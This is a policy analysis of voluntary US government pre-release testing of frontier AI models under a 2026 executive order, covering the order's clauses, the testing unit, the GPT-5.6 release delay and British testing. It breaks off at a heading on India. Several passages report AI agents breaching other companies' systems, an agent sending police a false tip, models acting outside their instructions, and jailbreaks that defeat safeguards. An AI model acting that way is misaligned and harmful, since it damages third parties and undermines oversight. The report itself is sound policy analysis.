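# What a government can do to an AI model release without a licensing law

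## What voluntary pre-release review is and what the order leaves unsaid

Voluntary pre-release review is government testing of an AI model, which the developer is free to refuse, before the model is made available to outsiders. In the United States it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Testers look for national security risks, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems. No federal law makes release depend on the result. Such a law would create a licensing regime like the one for medicines, which drug companies may not sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them.

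Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 to set up the current American reviews, contains no rule for how officials should respond to a finding, meaning a conclusion from the review that a model poses a national security risk. Suppose government testers have had a model for three weeks and conclude that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software with little human help. The company plans to release it in nine days. An official could ask the company to wait, press it to add safeguards, look for some other law under which to order a halt, or do nothing.

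### Three kinds of action and two kinds of release

A government can act on a finding in three ways. It can block the release for a fixed period or until officials agree to it. It can require mitigation, which lets the release go ahead with changes such as stronger refusals, closer monitoring of accounts, or limiting the riskiest functions to vetted customers. It can also intervene after release by suspending the model, withdrawing it or narrowing who may have it. These overlap in practice, since an order not to release a model until a safeguard works both blocks the release and requires mitigation, but they call for different legal powers.

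The usefulness of the last of these depends on how the company releases its model. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's servers, and customers send it requests without ever holding a copy. The provider can add a filter overnight, close an account or switch the whole model off. With open weights, the company publishes the numerical parameters that training produced, and anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model unobserved. An order to the developer cannot recover those copies. Users can also remove the safeguards inside an open-weight model by retraining it until it stops refusing requests.

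The government, then, can do almost nothing about an open-weight model after its release. It can still suspend access to a hosted model, but that does nothing about flaws that attackers have already found with the model's help, or about weights that have already been stolen. Holding back one company's model also doesn't remove the capability from the world. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren points to research that used open-weight systems to reproduce the kind of vulnerability-hunting that had caused alarm in Claude Mythos, a hosted model from Anthropic. On that evidence, a delay gives defenders time to patch, but how much time depends on competitors whose models the government may not be testing.

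### Testing by agreement, 2023 to 2026

American testing by agreement goes back to July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised internal and external security testing before release, done partly by independent experts. They also agreed to release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". The pledge gave government testers no role. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, observed that week that the pledge also specified no common set of tests or benchmarks.

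Ben Buchanan, one of the pledge's authors, has since said that the White House knew in 2023 that promises alone would not be enough, and that Biden issued an executive order for that reason. He was speaking to the reporter David Sanger after Trump and six technology companies signed another voluntary accord in September 2026, the subject of Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. Biden's order, of October 2023, led to a small testing unit in the Commerce Department, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the unit survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. (It became CAISSI in autumn 2026.)

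In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* when the news came out.

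On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department extended the programme to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the unit had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. The announcement mentions only "voluntary product improvements" as a consequence of a bad result, and the 2024 announcement offered feedback. Neither describes any step the government would take if a company ignored the testers' findings.

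*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), by the government procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman, describes the five companies as the leading closed-model developers. The testing therefore mainly reached firms whose hosted models can still be switched off, rather than firms that release open weights. Meta, which had signed the 2023 pledge, was not named in either round of agreements.

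### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order, published on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* page, is an instruction from the president to his own agencies. Much of it concerns the government's own defences: hardening federal networks, hiring cybersecurity specialists, and forming a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Under section 4, the Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 deals with models awaiting release.

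Section 3(a) gives officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA, the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, that phrase could refer only to setting the threshold. Lawyers have generally taken it to cover decisions about individual models too; Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) states that the NSA makes the final decision on which models meet the threshold. This broader reading is more workable because someone has to apply the secret standard, and the NSA keeps it.

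The category depends on cyber capability alone, so a system that could coach a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. Developers also cannot look up the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that companies may not know in advance whether a model meets it, and that the public has no opportunity to comment on the criteria as it usually would on a federal standard. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies. Tillipman finds nothing in the text that makes the NSA Director's determination depend on a developer's request.

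Tillipman likens designation to a classified risk label, a judgment that a model has crossed a capability threshold serious enough to call for special handling. A designated model may still be fit for release with good safeguards, but section 3(a) gives officials no guidance on how to weigh a model's capabilities against its safeguards.

Section 3(b), the voluntary part, directs the same officials to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" ask whether a model under development is a covered frontier model, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. Access lasts "up to 30 days" before the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, the window closes when the first outside organisations get the model, which is sooner than the public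 launch that news summaries often give as the end point. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered five would still meet the clause's terms.

The clause does not require the company to hold the model back if the testers are unhappy on the thirtieth day, or even to wait for their answer, and it does not require the testers to have an answer by then. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House adviser on AI, says it is easy to imagine a developer rushing to market instead of waiting on a federal process. Her comment appears in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026), a collection by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues from the Atlantic Council, a think tank. She also expects companies to be unsure which agency to deal with, because the NSA's process now runs alongside CAISI's older one.

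Under section 3(c), the disclaimer, nobody may read section 3 as authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" covering the development, publication, release or distribution of new AI models. This is only a rule for interpreting section 3. An agency that wanted to set up a permit system could not cite section 3 as its authority, but section 3(c) does not address whether it could rely on another law. Congress also remains free to pass a licensing statute. Matt Petit, in the same Atlantic Council collection, overstates the clause when he writes that it prohibits agencies from mandating code audits, licences or permits before release. The signed text contains no such prohibition and does not mention code audits.

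Of the three forms of action, the disclaimer comes closest to covering blocking, since "preclearance" means a standing requirement to obtain approval before release. It does not mention mitigation, although a rule that no covered model may be released without a given safeguard would look much like a permit with conditions. It also does not mention suspending a model already in use, and its reference to "new" models suggests that the drafters were not thinking of that case.

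Section 5(a) provides that nothing in the order shall "impair or otherwise affect" the authority that the law gives to a department, an agency or its head. Presidents put this sentence in nearly every executive order, so its presence here is not evidence of a hidden plan for AI. The Commerce Department's powers over exports and the Pentagon's powers over its suppliers were the same on 3 June 2026 as on 1 June. Together, sections 3(c) and 5(a) rule out the order as a basis for a new permit and leave existing powers intact. An official who wants to compel action on a finding therefore has to use a power from outside the order, as the administration did when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its model Fable 5.

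Under section 5(c), another standard sentence, the order creates no right or benefit enforceable in court against the United States. A company that lends its model for testing cannot sue under the order if the review overruns 30 days, officials withhold the assessment, or the NSA wrongly places the model above or below the threshold. Tillipman sums up the company's position as discretion on the way in, no guaranteed process during the review and no remedy under the order afterwards. The company still keeps whatever rights it has under the Constitution and statutes, and would rely on those if an agency used one of its older powers.

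### From the May draft to the signed text

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the order in front of technology executives on 21 May 2026. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead on AI. Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that a voluntary review could become licensing in all but name, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Officials had earlier considered mandatory reviews, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), and some had talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump Signs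 Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). They had dropped both ideas before the May draft.

The episode is odd because the draft already contained the answer to Sacks's objection. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text in full, and sections 3(c), 5(a) and 5(c) of that text match those in the order Trump signed twelve days later, without a ceremony. The substantive change was in section 3(b), which cut the maximum access period from 90 days to 30. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and the signed version also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed practically the same document.

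There were serious arguments for and against the 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the draft, conceded that a company taking part would ship later than one that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff to keep up, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. But Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council observed that Washington had needed roughly two months to organise a response to Mythos, and asked whether 30 days would give slower institutions enough time. They disagreed about how long the government could look at a model. In these accounts, nobody argues about what it should do if it finds something bad, and that question was as unsettled after the redrafting as it had been in May.

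### The missing clause

The only consequences the order attaches to covered frontier model status are forms of access. The government may see the model early under section 3(b), and trusted partners may have it before the public does. Section 2(c) adds that federal guidance should help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The designation exists largely to give defenders a powerful tool before attackers have it, and the order never makes the designation a reason to withhold a model from anyone.

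A clause on consequences would have to specify which official decides that a risk is too great, by what standard, what that official may then require, for how long, and how the company can contest it. The order contains none of this. In the week of the signing, Nitansha Bansal wrote in the Atlantic Council collection that the process would be only as effective as, among other things, "what actions will follow if serious risks are identified".

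The order does not specify what happens to a company that declines to take part. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted this gap and thought agencies might use it to create incentives. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, expected companies that stay out to face informal pressure, or damage to their reputation as their peers sign up. The order also does not specify what a company owes the government if it takes the test and does badly.

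The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, described gaps in the order five weeks after the signing in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order does not define a covered frontier model. It relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Service also found it unclear what resources the technical work, such as building the benchmark, would have and which organisations should do it. It warned that coverage could fail if major developers declined to take part, if agencies drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short to reveal the risks.

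The list does not include what happens after a finding. The Congressional Research Service came close to raising this in its closing paragraph, which suggested that Congress might compare the order's voluntary approach with the administration's decision to make Anthropic suspend a model, and consider how that decision would affect companies' willingness to comply. People disagree about whether the omission is a defect or sensible restraint. The agencies had a chance to address it in the framework that section 3(b) called for, which was due by 1 August. An official said in August that they had finished the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

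## Turning a test result into a finding

A pre-release review has five steps. A company submits a model, testers examine it, the NSA Director decides whether to designate it a covered frontier model, an official concludes that it poses a national security risk, and an official decides what to do. Executive Order 14409 assigns the testing process to a group of agencies and the designation to the NSA Director, but it does not assign anyone to make the national security finding or decide what to do about it.

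### From submission to decision

The developer decides whether to submit its model, and can ask in advance whether the model counts as covered. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that a company might ask because, if it underestimated its own model, it could unintentionally break its voluntary commitment by releasing it. The White House order doesn't require the company or the government to disclose that a model has been submitted for review.

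The order does not specify which agency's staff run the classified benchmark on a given model, and CAISI was already examining unreleased models under its own agreements. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to unnamed people quoted in the June Hindustan Times report *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

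Before designating a model, the NSA Director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The designation is not in itself a finding, and it becomes public only if somebody chooses to announce it.

An NSA analyst, the acting head of the Commerce unit or the National Cyber Director could write a memo concluding that a release would endanger the country, but under the order the memo would not bind anyone. The decision would then fall to an official with the power to act under another law, or to the president, who can direct that official.

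### The framework of August 2026

The framework that the agencies finished by 1 August may supply some of these missing details. A White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was complete but did not describe its contents. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported for Reuters that the tests measure hacking capability, but the official gave her no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House also would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

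The companies may not have known much more. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details on the day the White House was due to brief them, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. But Axios had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, tportal's Croatian account of the story. Both reports can be true if the agencies didn't circulate the final text. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way, and noted that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not read.

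Most of the reported contents come from Axios, which spoke to three people connected to the order. The Blaze (2026), which does not name them, relays the main points:

- The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities and exempts open ones.
- Submitted models run in secure environments to which several officials have access.
- Company employees face limits on using the new model for 30 days during the review.
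- The framework and the testing process remain classified.

The last point conflicts with tportal's report that a White House official told Axios the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. Perhaps only the benchmark is classified, as the order requires, and the White House is withholding the rest. Whether a document is classified matters inside a company because engineers without security clearances can read an unclassified one and prepare for the review.

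If the report is right, the exemption for open models is the most important of these terms, because it would leave out the releases that nobody can reverse. Early access for trusted partners does suit hosted models better, since their providers can widen access in stages. The order itself contains no exemption for open models; section 3(a) refers simply to "AI models". The report of the exemption relies on unnamed sources at second hand, and outsiders could not check it against the framework's text, which was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

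### The testers' position

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) got its new name after Trump told agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The unit receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the unit's parent agency, has also been its acting director. An official who wanted to delay a large company's product based on a CAISSI result would be relying on a small unit with a part-time head.

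That official couldn't point to a published report either. In June, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the unit to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to the unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times report. White House officials also told it to take down the announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The unit continued testing internally. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, three months after the order's deadline, the Associated Press found that the unit was still not publishing.

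Publication lets outside researchers check a method and lets a company dispute it publicly. Without publication, the public has to take an official's word for a finding. OpenAI, whose models the unit tests, has argued for preserving the unit and increasing its funding.

The unit's reporting lines have shifted too. On 12 October The Information, citing a White House official, reported a plan to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the unit. The Associated Press then reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House arrangement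 was informal and that officials at the unit had recently been asked to report to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit prominence and money. None of these accounts describes an altered result. The unit was never independent in the way a court is, since NIST belongs to the Commerce Department and the president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary. But the arrangement gives people who must weigh the political consequences of a finding a new chance to see the evidence before anyone writes the finding.

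Companies can also use other testers. The six that signed the White House's September accord promised audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A company that disliked a government result could therefore answer it with one from a private firm whose access it controls. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays in that situation.

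### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He gave it the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America in the lead, according to his post as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The White House did not release details of the group's powers. The Wall Street Journal and Politico reported on a copy of its charter, and UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* summarises their accounts, citing Deutsche Welle. The group is to recommend changes in the law and report on AI risks to Trump and his chief of staff within 120 days. It may also consider a law requiring laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking attacks and bypassed safeguards.

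The reported charter gives the force no power to test a model, make a finding or stop a release. Such power over private companies would have to come from a statute or the Constitution, not from a president's announcement. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Clayton has said the group will review current law and explore what Congress might do.

Its members, however, run agencies that do have powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists among the vice chairs Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. The group would be a natural place to settle a disagreement between the NSA and the Commerce Department about a model, but no published document gives it that job. Its chairman has said he worries about delay, telling the Journal that "the risk of not being first is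 high."

### Four findings that call for different remedies

"National security risk" can mean at least four things, and an official who doesn't know which one the testers found may choose a remedy that doesn't address it.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do, such as breaking into a corporate network without help. Finding one in a hosted model supports a staged release, in which defenders get the model early and patch the flaws it finds, while other customers wait or get a version without the riskiest functions. The delay needs a purpose, since the model will still have the capability when the delay ends. For an open-weight model, the only dependable remedy is not to publish the weights.

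A safeguard fails when a jailbreak makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. The jailbreak report on Anthropic's Fable 5 described this kind of failure. The sensible response is to hold the release until a repair passes the same test, which might take days, and to watch for accounts that try the jailbreak. The severity of the failure depends on what the jailbreak lets users get from the model. If a search engine would supply the same information, the jailbreak does little harm.

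If someone could steal a model's weights, the fault is in the company's security, and testers can't find it by prompting the model. They would have to inspect servers, access lists and staff vetting. Postponing the launch does little to prevent theft, because the weights sit on the company's machines whether or not customers can use the model. Tightening security and giving fewer people access do help. The order mentions "insider-risk" protection only as a condition of the government's own access to a model. The reported 30-day limit on employees' use might reduce the risk, but it might also hinder the engineers who have to fix what the testers find.

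The remaining case is a model that acts outside its instructions. Days before officials confirmed the framework, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, Rozen reported. The Associated Press reported that an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Refusals aimed at malicious users do little here, because the user may have asked for something harmless. Remedies include fewer permissions, isolation from the internet, and human approval for risky steps. They must also cover the developer's own use of the model, since an agent can do damage from inside the company before launch.

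This last problem is also hard to test for. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that older methods measure only the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss serious mistakes made along the way. Testers need the full record of the agent's steps, and there is no standard process for this kind of testing.

### What a British test established

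On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a test that simulates the IT network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the attack, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours and had no human help. AISI said that the models beat the test the first time it was used, and that it had not seen models carry out original security research on their own before.

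This is good evidence of a dangerous capability. One success proves that a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed. The test also can't show the models' limits, because both finished it.

The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting in attacks. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it believes the models can do more than it has reported. But the danger to a real company could be lower than the results suggest, because its security staff might notice an intruder within an hour and its attackers would be using the public version, with safeguards on. An official would need separate evidence on how well those safeguards hold, who will have access, and whether rival models can already do the same.

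The test also provides no evidence about stolen weights, and little about models acting outside their instructions. The research surprised AISI, but it was done to carry out the attack the testers had assigned.

The report's timing also limited its use. GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale by late November, when thezvi's post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quoted an OpenAI researcher advertising access for $20 a month. The post also complained of frequent "mission creep", which is only one commentator's impression, but Zero Energy was not built to measure that behaviour. AISI often tests models before launch and may have warned OpenAI privately. But an official who first read the result in December could only ask for tighter safeguards or limits on a model that customers were already using.

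### Thirty days on a calendar

If a serious test takes five months to build, reviewers with a 30-day window must arrive with their tests ready. How many of those days they would get is hard to work out from the order. Take an invented schedule for a model in 2027:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The company asks whether its model is covered |
| 8 March | The NSA Director designates it |
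| 12 March | Government testers get working access |
| 24 March | The company substitutes a version with new safeguards |
| 31 March | Planned release to trusted partners |
| 21 April | Planned public launch |

The 30-day window before the partner release on 31 March opens on 1 March, a week before the designation. But section 3(b) offers access to covered models, and the NSA presumably has to test a model to learn whether it is covered. The order does not specify whether that earlier testing counts toward the 30 days. In this example the testers get 19 days with the model before the partners do.

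An agency might prefer to count thirty days forward. The period would end on 17 March if counted from the company's question, on 7 April if counted from the designation, and on 11 April if counted from working access. By either April date, the partners would already have the model.

The substitution on 24 March raises the question of whether the testers get more time. If a new version restarts the count, the window runs until 23 April, two days after the public launch. If it doesn't, the testers have one week with a model that differs from the one they were studying. The order has no procedure for extending the window, although a company can agree to more time. The company also sets the date from which the window is counted back, so the testers would have had ten days if it had moved the partner release to 22 March.

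Suppose the testers report on 29 March that the new safeguards fail, and the NSA and the Commerce Department cannot agree on how serious this is. The planned window ends on 31 March. Some proposed laws set a fixed outcome for a missed deadline, but the order treats the government's silence as neither approval nor refusal. It also leaves open whether the testers keep their access during the three weeks before the public launch.

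The secret framework may settle some of this. The Blaze relays an Axios account of 30 days of limits on company staff. This suggests a fixed review period, whereas the order sets only a maximum, but the account doesn't specify what starts the 30 days. Under the order's published terms, if officials want more time on 31 March, they have to ask the company for it.

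## Asking a company to delay or limit a release

A company can refuse when officials ask for more time. OpenAI agreed in June 2026 when the White House asked it to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he did not want releases to work this way in the long term. The request came about three weeks after Trump signed the executive order, before agencies had built the review framework that the order called for.

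### Why a company agrees

Officials can ask a company to postpone a launch, start with fewer customers, let the government comment on who those customers are, or withhold the model from a particular recipient. They can make the request by phone, without publishing a reason or proving that the model is dangerous. If an implied threat backs the request, the request becomes informal pressure, which lawyers call jawboning.

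The company has to weigh what it would lose by waiting against what might happen if it refuses. The government may hold a legal power that would hurt the company more than the delay. Two weeks before OpenAI's launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company suspended both models for all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government is also a large customer, and the same officials may review a company's next model.

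Suppose a two-week delay would cost a company $5 million a day, or $70 million in all. A forced shutdown after launch would last 60 days and cost $10 million a day, or $600 million in all, because the company would lose revenue it already had. Refusing the delay would then cost more on average if the company put the chance of a shutdown above about 12 percent. A recent example involving a competitor is enough to prompt this calculation, even if the official makes no threat.

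Companies also agree because they hope to gain something. OpenAI's launch statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), called the limited release the strongest path to a broad one within weeks. OpenAI was also working with the administration on the framework and on a repeatable process for later models, so cooperating gave it a chance to influence rules it would have to follow. It had less to lose to its closest rival because Fable 5 was off the market until 1 July. OpenAI was also considering delaying its stock market listing, according to a New York Times report relayed in Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, and a company in that position has an extra reason to avoid a public fight with the government.

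If a company agrees, officials may expect the same next time. This is probably why OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the statement that announced it. OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", and argued that limited access kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

### GPT-5.6 from request to release

OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. Altman then told staff in a memo that the government wanted the company to begin with a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The Information obtained the memo, which news outlets date to 24 or 25 June. Stan (2026) says in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director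 and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold (2026) reported that a source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos. Gold also found companies confused about which agency was in charge, because the White House had made this request while the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic. According to Techopedia, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval. Such a call would matter a great deal in court, but the claim is second-hand, and OpenAI's launch statement does not mention a call.

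The limited preview began on 26 June and covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman posted that it was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. His post is the best evidence that the request changed the release, because he gave both the original plan and the reason for dropping it.

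The accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. OpenAI's statement describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI notified the government. Altman's memo and the Axios report refer to approval. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports a description from OpenAI that falls between the two, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. A case where officials rejected a customer and OpenAI had to decide whether to go ahead anyway would have settled the question, but none of these accounts reports one.

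No government finding about GPT-5.6 is public. OpenAI's own tests put the model below "Cyber Critical", the top level of cyber risk in the company's safety policy. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also said that benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards and "a phased release". OpenAI therefore had its own safety reason for a slow release, although Altman's post suggests that it would have moved faster without the request.

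On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead with a broad launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI had run further tests and that OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. That night OpenAI announced that it would release all three versions on 9 July. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reported that the company also immediately widened the preview to customers worldwide. The general release came 13 days after the preview began.

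A White House official rejected the term "green light". "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official was right about the law, because the executive order created no permit, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI needed permission in practice. OpenAI had said in June that the government supported a broader launch "barring any concerns" from further testing, and it announced the launch date only after the testing and meetings. Nobody has published evidence of what officials would have done if OpenAI had launched on 2 July without waiting for them.

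It is also hard to tell whether the 13-day delay made anyone safer. It gave CAISI time to test, and OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the model's safeguards for two more weeks. But neither the government nor OpenAI has credited the delay with a particular fix, and the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

Critics on both the left and the right called the episode licensing under another name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technology companies, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Without published criteria, a company cannot tell whether officials are treating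 it worse than its competitors, and it has nowhere to appeal.

### Keeping models from British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI, the British testing institute, until the US government had tested them, Politico reported on the 24th. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026).

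A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons: the government wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were American. The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If this was a policy, the administration had not published it. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek account of the Politico story, describes the companies as choosing between withholding their models from one of the world's best-resourced government testers and risking the White House's displeasure.

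Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request. It had made its Mythos 5.1 model available only to a set of American organisations and had not given it to AISI. But the company did not explain why it left AISI out, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee before the Politico story appeared. Anthropic may therefore have withheld the model because of the request or for another reason. De Zoete also wrote that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits the official's description only if American testers had finished with Astra first.

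The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported that companies could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. Reuters' account of the reversal, published in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), includes no official explanation. A government can easily withdraw a request that creates no legal document, but companies will find it hard to know when the request has ended or whether it will come back.

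Unlike the GPT-5.6 request, this one had a downside for safety. Limiting customers gives testers more time, whereas keeping a model from AISI removes a tester far better funded than CAISI and makes it less likely that anybody finds a serious flaw before launch.

### Releases after GPT-5.6

There is no public evidence that officials asked a company to delay or limit the release of a later model to customers. Mythos 5.1 is the closest case. According to tbreak, Anthropic's announcement described coordination with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. That wording is consistent with either an official request or the company consulting the government by choice.

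Other developers have given their own reasons for holding back. Google released Gemini 4 Argon first to vetted cybersecurity experts at the end of September. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that capabilities at this level required a phased approach, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google was also giving the US government early access under the voluntary process, so officials could have asked for limits, but nothing published indicates that they did. On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the pause as the company's own decision in an essay described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

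The lack of evidence for later requests is only weak evidence that officials stopped making them. The public learned about the GPT-5.6 request from a leaked memo and about the British one from unnamed sources. If a company agreed privately and described the delay or limit as its own precaution, there would be little evidence of the request.

### India's permission advisory of 2024

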